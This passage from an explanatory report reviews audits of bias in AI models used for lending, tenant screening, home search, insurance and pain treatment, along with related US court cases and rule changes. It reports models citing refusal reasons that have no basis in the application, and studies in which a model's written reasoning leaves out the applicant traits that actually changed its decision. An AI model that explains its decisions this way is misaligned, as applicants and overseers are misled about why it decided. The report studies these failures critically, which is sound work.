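The neighbourhood also affected the reasons for refusal, even when the model refused both versions of an application. Mistral, which looked fair on refusals alone, gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic tracts in New York and 2.56 for the matching White tracts. It chose "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract cases and 7.7% of the White-tract cases.

Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history for 52.6% of applicants in Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of the same applicants in White tracts, although the prompt didn't include any credit history. Llama 3.1 cited collateral, the value of the home securing the loan, more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations. The loan was the same share of the home's value in both versions.

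Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with those of the original lenders, using the measure

similarity = number of reasons on both lists ÷ number of reasons on either list

If a lender cited only debts and a model cited debts, collateral and "Other", the similarity would be one third. Average similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Qwen did worst, partly because it often cited five or six of the nine reasons. For the other three models, similarity was usually slightly lower for the minority version. The lender saw that version of the application, so the extra reasons mostly came from the model rather than from any problem the lender had found.

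Telling a model to be fair could make its reasons vaguer. Under the basic instructions, models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 comparisons (four models with 15 combinations each). This rose to 35 when the models were told to be fair and 29 when they acted as an examiner. The paper's abstract presents this increase as the general effect of anti-bias instructions, but its detailed results show a fall to 15 when models were told to ignore the neighbourhood. That instruction also led Llama 3.1 to cite credit history more often for minority tracts.

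### How far these results reach

Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but the prompt stated the tract's minority share as a number. The experiment therefore shows how these models respond to an explicit racial statistic about an area. A lender's agent given only an address would have to infer or look up that share before it could respond to it.

Income differences that remain after matching are another possible explanation for the gap. White tracts tend to be richer, so the closest match may often be slightly richer than the original tract. A model could reasonably give some weight to that, but a difference of at most 10% is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap by itself.

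Real lenders had also rejected all the applicants. Many were probably borderline cases, in which a small influence can change the decision, so the gap among all mortgage applicants would probably be smaller. The prompts contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the neighbourhood may have had more influence than it would in a full application. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that they used a generic chat format instead of each model's own, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions.

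The models are small and date from around 2024. A bank is more likely to rent a much larger model, and these results can't show how that model would behave.

### Audits that state the applicant's race

Bowen and colleagues tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They took 1,000 real applications, labelled each one once as coming from a Black applicant and once as coming from a White applicant, and gave each version three different credit scores, for 6,000 in total. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and recommended interest rates for them that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. For applicants with a fairly low credit score of 654, the gaps were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points. On an average loan, that would cost a Black borrower around $35,000 in extra interest over 30 years. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and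 Meta showed similar patterns.

The gap was much smaller when the model had to infer race. In conference slides with the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 1.3 points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates when only the applicant's name suggested race. When only the city suggested it, the gap in approvals was not significant and the gap in rates was 6 basis points. These tests are closer to real lending, where software wouldn't normally be told the applicant's race. The slides also report that 70-year-olds were approved 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and paid 17 basis points more, and that there was no significant difference between men and women.

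Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 actual loans whose repayment they could follow to test whether a real difference in risk could explain the model's higher rates for Black borrowers. Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. After adjustment for credit score, debts and size of loan relative to the home's value, the model's recommended interest rates showed no significant racial gap when its input omitted race, but were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when the input included it. Including race therefore probably made the model's pricing less accurate.

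Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found less consistent results across five open models. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and stated each one's race. Given a full financial profile, every model quoted Black applicants an average rate 5 to 32 basis points higher than White applicants. Given only a credit score, Command R quoted Black applicants 97 basis points less. The full profile shrank the gap in three models but widened it in the other two, so the gap can't come only from models using race to guess at risk when financial details are missing.

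They also replaced the statement of race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Mormon church. When given a full financial profile, every model still quoted Howard applicants higher rates on average, by 1 to 16 basis points. When given only a credit score, one model quoted them rates 42 basis points higher, while Command R quoted them rates 13 basis points lower. This comparison changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

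The audits disagree about whether telling a model to be unbiased helps. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. Agarwal and colleagues saw no such improvement when they told smaller models to be fair. GPT-4 Turbo may follow instructions better. A model may also disregard the line "Race: Black" more easily than a statistic that looks like an ordinary fact about the property. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions may hide a bias without removing it, which fits Tripathy and Buckmann's finding that a model with equal approval rates still tracked race internally.

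### Tests of newer models

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models from 12 developers rate a $10,000 loan application on a scale from 0 to 100. The applicant's income, debts, savings and credit score stayed the same, while the prompt varied their race, sex, age group, education and whether they were a citizen of a Western country. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, for 5,760 ratings in total.

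Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White ones on average, and women 0.53 points higher than men. Older applicants scored 0.41 points lower. Fourteen of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than White ones.

White men without a degree, the group in the title, had the lowest average rating at 75.87, 2.94 points below Black women with a degree. Education accounts for about half of that difference, since a degree alone raised the average rating by 1.54 points. Education is not a protected characteristic, and a lender might argue that it helps to predict repayment. The group had the lowest rating in only half of the models.

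These ratings are weak evidence about who would get a loan. A one-point difference matters only if it moves an applicant across the lender's cut-off, and Chupilkin tested a single, fairly solid financial profile. Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among applicants with weaker finances. Stating race and sex outright also makes it easy for a model to recognise a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which used names instead, found no significant demographic differences in lending.

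Mortgage companies already use assistants built on language models to help staff check applications. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this work in *MortarBench*. In one test, they added deposits from people with common names to an applicant's bank statement and asked the model which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names.

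Much of this depended on the script the names were written in. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but none of the same names in Latin letters, which are far more likely on a US bank statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of these names in either script, and 40% of the English names. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only ten names per language.

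A loan officer who sees a flagged deposit may ask for more documents, and an applicant who can't supply them may end up with an incomplete application rather than a refusal. An audit of approval rates alone would miss this. Tidalwave, a mortgage AI company, part-funded the study and some of its staff co-wrote it, so the company has an interest in showing that ordinary models need improvement.

MortarBench is the closest of these tests to an agent's work, but the models answered one question at a time about documents in the prompt. No published audit seems to have tested a lending agent on a whole application, from collecting documents to deciding and explaining the decision.

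### What a refusal must explain

Under Regulation B, a federal rule summarised by Agarwal and colleagues, a US lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision in the adverse action notice. It can't just refer to its internal standards or policies.

Suppose a lender refuses Ruth's loan because her debts are too high for her income. If the notice gives this reason, she can pay off a credit card before applying again. She may also notice that the lender has counted a loan she has already repaid, and ask for a correction. If the notice lists only "Other", she doesn't know what to change or dispute. When one group gets vague reasons more often, its members are therefore at a disadvantage in their next application too. According to a study of real lenders cited by Agarwal and colleagues, applicants of colour already get "Other" more often than comparable White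 applicants.

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can calculate the reasons for a credit decision. In an invented example, Ruth gets 38 of 40 points for past repayments, 12 of 30 for existing debts and 15 of 20 for savings. She loses the most points, 18, for her debts, so they are the principal reason. A language model doesn't add up points this way. It generates an explanation one word at a time, like any other text, and the explanation can sound convincing but leave out whatever changed the decision.

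Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on seven models' decisions that the models left out of their written reasoning. They had one language model suggest details that might affect a decision, then tested pairs of applications that differed in only one detail. They counted a detail as an unstated influence if it changed decisions significantly but the models' written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

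On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning mentioned it only 12.4% of the time. In two versions of one application, the debt-to-income ratio was the same, but the model treated it as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one.

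If a lender copied the first explanation into a notice, the lender would be telling the applicant to reduce debts that had not determined the decision. The lender can check a stated reason by changing that factor and running the application again. If lowering the debts never changes the decision, the debts were probably not the main reason for it.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a case about its lending practices. The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The office also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent notices with inaccurate reasons for refusal.

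The college default rate is a similar kind of proxy to the university names in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, but its business purpose is more obvious because it measures whether earlier students repaid. A lender that uses it still judges applicants by what other people did. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether predicting repayment this way was justified.

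## What happens in housing, insurance and everyday services?

In the main court cases about housing software, tenants who pay with government vouchers say that scores and chatbots excluded them. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 sometimes recommended different neighbourhoods to home buyers of different races, but newer models ranked a fixed list of flats almost identically for everyone. In insurance, the main evidence is an undecided lawsuit over claims handling. In a large test of medical advice, the choice of model mattered far more than who the patient was.

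Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. A lawsuit contains allegations, and companies that settle usually admit no wrongdoing. A test of a model shows only how it treats invented people. Figures for real customers show who does worse, but often not how much of the difference is due to software.

### Tenant scores

A tenant-screening company collects an applicant's credit and criminal history for the landlord, and may turn it into a score. The score can exclude people unfairly if it includes something that has little to do with paying rent, or leaves out something relevant.

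In May 2022, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued the screening company SafeRent in Massachusetts on behalf of applicants with housing vouchers, which cover part of a low-income tenant's rent. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, alleges that SafeRent's applicant score relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting, and that landlords therefore refused voucher holders disproportionately often, especially Black and Hispanic ones.

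The housing authority pays, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. For a $1,500 flat, that is more than $1,095 a month, regardless of the tenant's credit card debt. The plaintiffs said that SafeRent's score ignored these payments and that landlords couldn't adjust the score.

The law firm also cites median credit scores from October 2021, which were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. These differences make a racial gap in SafeRent's scores likely, but they don't show how large that gap was or how well SafeRent's scores predicted unpaid rent.

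SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision, Fortune (2024) reports. The judge let the housing claims go ahead in July 2023. The two sides went to mediation before the usual exchange of evidence, so the score was never publicly tested in the case.

SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, of which $1.175 million went into a fund for refused applicants and the costs of running it. For five years, it will not give landlords a score or a recommendation for voucher holders unless an independent body, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, has validated the score for use with voucher holders. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. SafeRent can still send landlords the applicant's underlying records, so a landlord can still refuse the same people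 because of their debts.

An older case against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, went to trial and ended differently. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. Her landlord refused in April 2016 because CoreLogic's software had reported a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in another state, but the building manager could see only that a record existed. The charge was gone a year later, and the landlord let Mikhail move in 14 months after the refusal.

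In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that fair housing law can apply to a screening company, but that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal in this case. The landlord had chosen which offences mattered, how far back to look and what to do about a match. The SafeRent plaintiffs, by contrast, had alleged that landlords couldn't change the score and relied on it alone. If a landlord told an AI agent to find "reliable tenants", the agent would have to choose its own criteria, so it would probably be closer to the SafeRent score than to CoreLogic's adjustable filter.

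### Leasing chatbots

A leasing chatbot answers questions on a property company's website, so it can turn people away before they apply. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, asked about a flat near Chicago that the Harbor Group managed. Harbor's chatbot told her the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing organisation, which investigated more than 100 Harbor properties and sued Harbor and the chatbot's supplier, PERQ, in September 2023.

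Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleges that the chatbots gave voucher holders the same blanket refusal in several states. Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, so a ban on vouchers mainly affects them.

Open Communities calls the chatbot "preprogrammed", so the refusal probably came from a script somebody wrote in advance, not from a prejudice a language model had picked up. A paired audit that changed only the applicant's name would have found no difference, because a White voucher holder would have got the same reply. The software mainly made the alleged policy more consistent, since a letting agent might not know the rule or might bend it, but a chatbot repeats it to everyone at any hour.

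The parties settled in January 2024. According to Open Communities (2024), Harbor agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income and accepted two years of monitoring. Harbor must report voucher applications and refusals in eight states. PERQ agreed not to supply chatbots that automatically reject voucher holders in breach of fair housing law. Evanston Now reports that the companies admitted no wrongdoing and that any payment is confidential.

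Chatbots are easier to investigate than human letting agents. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that testers can start as many conversations as they like and keep the transcripts, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory of a phone call.

Software can also exclude people without a conversation. Fair housing groups tested Tenant Turner, a platform where prospective tenants book viewings, and complained in May 2024 that landlords could use its settings to stop voucher holders from booking for themselves. The company said that voucher holders could still contact the landlord directly. It removed the function, and in July 2026 it agreed to pay the groups $85,000 without admitting liability, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026). Having to phone for a viewing can put voucher holders at a disadvantage because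 a good flat can go to whoever sees it first.

### Neighbourhoods by race

A home-search assistant can exclude people from an area by not mentioning it. Human estate agents have long steered buyers of different races to different areas, which the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits. In 2024, Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 requests for housing advice to GPT-4 and found that it often recommended neighbourhoods where the user's own race was in the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. It also tended to recommend areas with fewer opportunities to voucher holders.

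*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model played an estate agent and recommended five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race. Some prompts added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools, and some also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, which produced 20,160 responses.

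They then ranked the ZIP codes in two ways, by the share of residents from the buyer's racial group and by how often the model recommended them. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings match:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of ZIP codes and d is the difference between a ZIP code's two ranks. This version of the formula assumes no ties. Identical rankings give ρ = 1 and opposite rankings give ρ = −1. If two rankings of five ZIP codes are the same except that first and second place are swapped, and so are fourth and fifth, then d is 1 or −1 for four of the ZIP codes and ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

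Counting the statistically significant correlations in the study's detailed results gives the following totals, out of at most 28 in each cell (seven models in four cities):

| Buyer | Race only | With wishes | With wishes and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards own group | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
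| White | 6 towards | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards |

In total, 63 of about 250 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13, so steering was real but far from universal. No model steered every group in every city, and in Houston the pattern was often the reverse of that in other cities.

Samad and colleagues conclude that adding a buyer's wishes to the prompt typically increased the number of models that steered. The totals support this mainly for White buyers. Part of the rise may also be statistical, because the tests with wishes apparently covered more ZIP codes and so could detect weaker correlations. In New York, a correlation of 0.27 was significant when the prompts included wishes, while in Chicago a correlation of 0.53 was only just significant without them.

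A model that recommends mostly White areas to White buyers isn't necessarily treating groups unequally, because it may recommend those areas to everyone. In Houston, some models that had to infer buyers' priorities recommended mostly White areas to Black and Hispanic buyers too. The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from Chicago. When families asked for good schools, parks and a strong sense of safety, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet recommended mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black buyers. These ZIP codes often scored low on income, employment and similar measures. The models mostly recommended the North Side to Hispanic and White buyers, and to buyers whose race the prompt didn't mention.

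These models are now old and had no internet access. Real users also rarely state their race when they ask about houses, though an agent might infer it from their emails or its memory of earlier conversations.

### Ranking the same flats

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) measured whether renters missed better homes, which ZIP codes can't show. The study gave models real New York listings and 150 invented renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the model had to recommend five of 120 listings. Of these, 40 met all the renter's requirements and 80 just missed one.

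Lo made each request in four versions: one with no name, one with a name typical of White Americans, one with a name typical of Black Americans, and one that mentioned a voucher. The listings and their order stayed the same. Lo ran the full test on GPT-5.6 Luna and a smaller one on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the other, mentioning a voucher led Claude to recommend flats that were about $28 a month cheaper. There were also no significant differences in 105 further comparisons, which covered the neighbourhoods of the recommended flats. Repeating the same request changed the results more than changing the renter's identity did.

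The service was equally poor for all renters. The models nearly always stayed within the renter's limits, but for 39% of the flats they recommended, the same list contained one that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. With the two OpenAI models, the better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper. Equally poor service still does more harm to renters with little money to spare.

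Lo's result is compatible with the evidence of steering because the tests differed. Samad and colleagues stated the buyer's race and let older models choose anywhere in a city, while Lo used names and a fixed list. An agent like Ruth's would have to choose where to search and then rank what it finds, and Lo says the result covers only the ranking. Lo's listings were also expensive, with a median rent of $4,200, compared with $2,385 for New Yorkers who had recently moved without rent assistance. Voucher holders may have a different experience with cheaper listings.

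For Ruth, the listings may be a bigger obstacle than the model. Lo notes that rental listings often omit accessibility features. An agent that searches for "step-free" will miss a step-free flat if the listing doesn't mention the entrance, however fairly the agent treats disabled users. The agent could ask the landlord, but only if it treats a missing detail as unknown rather than as a no.

### Why insurers can charge by risk

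An insurer doesn't know in advance what a customer will cost, so it starts from an estimate:

premium = chance of a claim × average cost of a claim + expenses and profit

If an insurer charged everyone the same, low-risk customers would leave for a cheaper competitor and high-risk customers would stay. The law therefore lets insurers charge more for higher risk, sometimes even when the risk is linked to a protected characteristic. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the American Academy of Actuaries described sex and disability as key criteria in traditional life insurance.

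Proxies are harder to judge in insurance than in hiring or letting, because a difference in average premiums between two groups may reflect a real difference in risk. An insurer can also defend almost any variable that predicts claims, including one that predicts them partly because it reveals race.

In an invented example, a home insurer has 100 customers from each of two racial groups and asks whether they have missed a bill in the past year. These are the average yearly claims:

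| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No missed bill | $800 (75 people) | $1,000 (25 people) |
| Missed bill | $900 (25 people) | $1,100 (75 people) |

Within each group, people who have missed a bill cost $100 more. Group B also costs $200 more in both rows, because more of its homes have old pipes, which the insurer doesn't ask about. Since the insurer doesn't record race either, it sees only that customers with a missed bill cost $1,050 on average and the others $850. If it ignores expenses and profit and charges these amounts, the surcharge for a missed bill is $200, twice the difference within either group. The reason is that group B makes up 75% of the customers with a missed bill and 25% of the rest:

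surcharge = $100 + $200 × (0.75 − 0.25) = $200

Half of the surcharge comes from the missed bill itself and half from its correlation with race. A person in group A who missed a bill but has sound pipes also pays for the risk of bad pipes.

The insurer could cut the surcharge to $100 and charge $900 and $1,000. It would collect the same total, and the difference between the groups' average premiums would fall from $100 to $50. But the premiums would be less accurate for group B, whose claims average $1,075. Alternatively, the insurer could remove the proxy by asking about the pipes directly. People with old pipes would then pay more, whatever their race, and could save money by replacing them. Yet if the pipes explain the whole $200, the difference between the groups' average premiums would grow from $100 to $250, because each group would now pay its full cost.

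People who think insurance is fair when everyone pays for their own risk will want the insurer to ask about the pipes. Those who think customers shouldn't pay for the effects of past segregation on housing may prefer the smaller surcharge. The arithmetic shows that an insurer has to use or estimate race to find out what makes up its surcharge, but it doesn't show which view of fairness is right.

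### Colorado's testing rules

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other traits, according to JD Supra's summary. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use such data to set up systems to detect unfair racial discrimination, and to correct any that state-required tests reveal. The regulation took effect in October 2025, and car and health insurers had to start reporting in July 2026, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

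The state has not yet decided what those tests will be. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 proposal for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, had sections on estimating applicants' race and on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. Testing the missed-bill variable in the example above might reveal that it works partly as a proxy, which checking premiums alone would not. A bulletin that Colorado reissued in June 2026 excuses insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts the testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

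Colorado insurers must have a system for detecting discrimination, but there is no official standard for deciding when they have found it. The regulation requires testing only for race, although the law itself also lists disability and sex. An insurer would not have to test how its model treats wheelchair users like Ruth.

### Huskey v. State Farm

Insurance is worth less to a customer who has to fight for each payment, even if the premium is the same. In December 2022, Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm, and Riian Wynn later joined the case. A storm had damaged the roofs of Wynn and her White neighbour, both State Farm customers. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer than her neighbour's, needed more paperwork and paid her less.

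The plaintiffs blame software that looks for signs of fraud and decides which claims need more scrutiny. Their main statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) describes:

| | White customers | Black customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% |
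| State Farm asked for more material | 46% | 64% |
| At least three contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The survey covers real customers, so it is more direct evidence than a test with invented ones. However, the plaintiffs supplied it, and the court did not check it. The published percentages don't show whether the two groups had similar damage or policies. The difference in paperwork is the strongest result, with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. The difference in contacts is weaker and doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. Even if all three differences are real, the survey can't show that software caused them, because staff also handle claims.

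The plaintiffs also describe a feedback loop similar to the one in predictive policing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 2% of claims in each group are fraudulent, and the insurer investigates a random 20% of Black customers' claims and a random 10% of White customers'. If every investigation is accurate, the insurer will uncover fraud in 0.4% of all Black customers' claims and 0.2% of all White customers'. A model trained on these totals would treat Black customers as twice as risky and send even more of their claims for investigation.

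In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but let the central claim continue, because home insurance is closely enough connected to the sale of a home for the Fair Housing Act to apply. The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact. Samad and colleagues note that the federal housing department proposed in 2026 to remove it from its rules. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The court had limited the first stage of evidence-gathering to the tools that separate possibly fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones.

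The allegations concern predictive software, not language models. The experiment in which personal agents recommended more expensive health plans to wealthy users tested agents acting for buyers, so it doesn't show how an insurer's own agent would set a premium or handle a claim.

### Pain relief and other help

Doctors give racial and ethnic minority patients less pain treatment than non-Hispanic White patients, and a medical assistant built on a language model could repeat the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested this with 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning on or off. Each configuration answered the same invented cases, including 50 written by clinicians.

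The answers varied far more between models, and between settings of the same model, than between patients. For the same reference patient, one configuration chose the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. The models also ran on different software and used different prompt formats, which may explain some of that range.

This is good news about bias within each model, but such variation can still produce unequal care. If two groups of patients mostly go to different hospitals, and one hospital's assistant recommends the high dose of opioids more readily than the other's, the groups will get different treatment. An audit of either assistant alone would find nothing wrong. It would also be unclear which group was worse off, since a high dose can harm a patient who doesn't need it.

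Young and Matthews tested answers to written cases, not an agent that reads a patient's record, arranges treatment and follows up. Their results also can't be extended to assistants for customer service or public benefits, where unequal help may take a different form. An assistant might ask a person with a foreign name for one more document, or give a fuller answer in English than in Spanish, without refusing anyone. The experiments on dialect don't show whether this happens either, because a model can rate a writer as less intelligent and still explain a benefits form to that person correctly.

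The State Farm survey suggests that a better way to test such services is to measure how much effort people need to use them. Testers could send an assistant pairs of requests that differ only in name, dialect or language, pursue each one to the end, and record how many messages, documents and days it took. Changing a few words may not be enough to detect bias against disabled people. For example, a chat window that closes after two minutes of silence shuts out people who need longer to type, even though the limit is the same for everyone. Testers would discover this only by typing as slowly as those people do.

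## Who is answerable in law when an agent discriminates?

In the United States, a lender, landlord or employer that uses an AI agent is generally legally responsible for the agent's decisions, much as it is for its staff's. The companies that make the software are held responsible less often, and the provider of a personal agent may not be liable at all when the agent is just shopping. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact, although individuals and states can still enforce it in most markets. European equality law covers a wider range of services, but the EU's special duties for AI in hiring, credit and insurance don't begin until December 2027.

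### Proving disparate treatment

Disparate treatment is easy to prove if the policy is written down. If a letting company instructs its agent in writing to discourage wheelchair users, Ruth needs little other evidence. Usually no such document exists, and US courts then apply a three-stage test. First, the claimant shows that she was qualified, that the company turned her down, and that the circumstances suggest discrimination. The company then gives a lawful reason for its decision. Finally, the claimant has to persuade the court that this reason is a pretext.

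At the last stage, a court could let an expert rerun an agent's decision with a different applicant, which can't be done with a manager's decision. But the agent's log will probably contain a respectable reason, which may not be the real one. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, an applicant's religion sometimes changed the model's decision without being mentioned in its written reasoning.

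Intent is the harder problem. Title VII bans employment decisions made "because of" race, sex and other traits. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites a case in which the Supreme Court read "because of" as a test of causation, so the trait must have made the difference to the decision. But the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* describes disparate treatment as requiring "a discriminatory intent or motive". When a human manager discriminates, the cause and the motive are usually the same, but a paired audit of a language model can show that a name changed the outcome even when nobody at the company wanted it to.

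The law is unsettled on whether a firm discriminates when it uses a model without knowing that the model is biased. One argument is that the firm's motive doesn't matter. US courts have long held that an employer with an explicit rule against hiring women for some job discriminates even if it means well, and a model that changes its answer when the name changes is in effect applying such a rule, though nobody wrote it. The opposing argument is that an employer chooses an explicit rule, whereas a firm that rented a model and never saw its bias didn't choose that bias.

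A firm that learns of the bias and keeps using the agent is in a weaker position, but the claimant might still lose. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a state's hiring preference for veterans. The state knew the preference would exclude most women but had not adopted it in order to exclude them. That case concerned the Constitution and a rule that never mentioned sex, so it gives less protection to a firm whose agent reacts to the names themselves.

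### Proving disparate impact

Disparate impact avoids the question of intent. A claim under Title VII goes through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel sets out:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

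In an invented example, a shop's hiring agent rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year. It passes 800 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, so women pass at 75% of the men's rate. The shop replies that people with long gaps in work tend to leave sooner. If its own records don't support this, it should lose at the second step. If the records do support it, the women might point to a short skills test that passes 780 men and 740 women and selects people who stay just as long.

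The first step is difficult when an agent weighs hundreds of inputs and has no single rule that an applicant can point to. Under an exception in the 1991 Civil Rights Act, the applicant can challenge the whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. An opaque model seems to qualify, though an employer could reply that testing one input at a time separates the parts.

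Disability law gives Ruth further protection that doesn't depend on intent. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring criteria that screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related. It also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as offering Ruth an alternative if she can't use an AI interview. Landlords have a similar duty under the Fair Housing Act.

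### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The agencies have since acted on credit, employment, housing and consumer protection.

The change in credit goes furthest. For almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test", under which a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, in force since 21 July, stating that the Act contains no such test. Using neutral criteria now breaks the rule only if they work as proxies that somebody "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a group. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core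 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* compares the old and new wording.

This wording leaves out the proxies that matter most with AI. If a lender's model learns by itself that some pattern of purchases predicts default, and the pattern correlates with race, nobody had the intent the rule requires.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover a lender's "acts or practices" and now covers only statements and images. To break the ban, a lender must also know, or have reason to know, that the statement would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The ban probably still covers a chatbot that tells Spanish speakers not to bother applying, but probably not one that just takes longer to answer them or never mentions the cheapest loan. For-profit lenders may also no longer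 use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. It argues, among other things, that the rule contradicts the Act, that 32 days was too short for public comment, and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

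In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. The Office would keep the three steps but make each one harder for applicants. From the time they file the complaint, applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. This is even harder with AI, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what the agent looked at. The employer would then only have to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants who propose an alternative would need specific evidence that it is equally effective. In the invented example, the shop would probably win with no records at all, since it isn't irrational to think that people with long gaps leave sooner.

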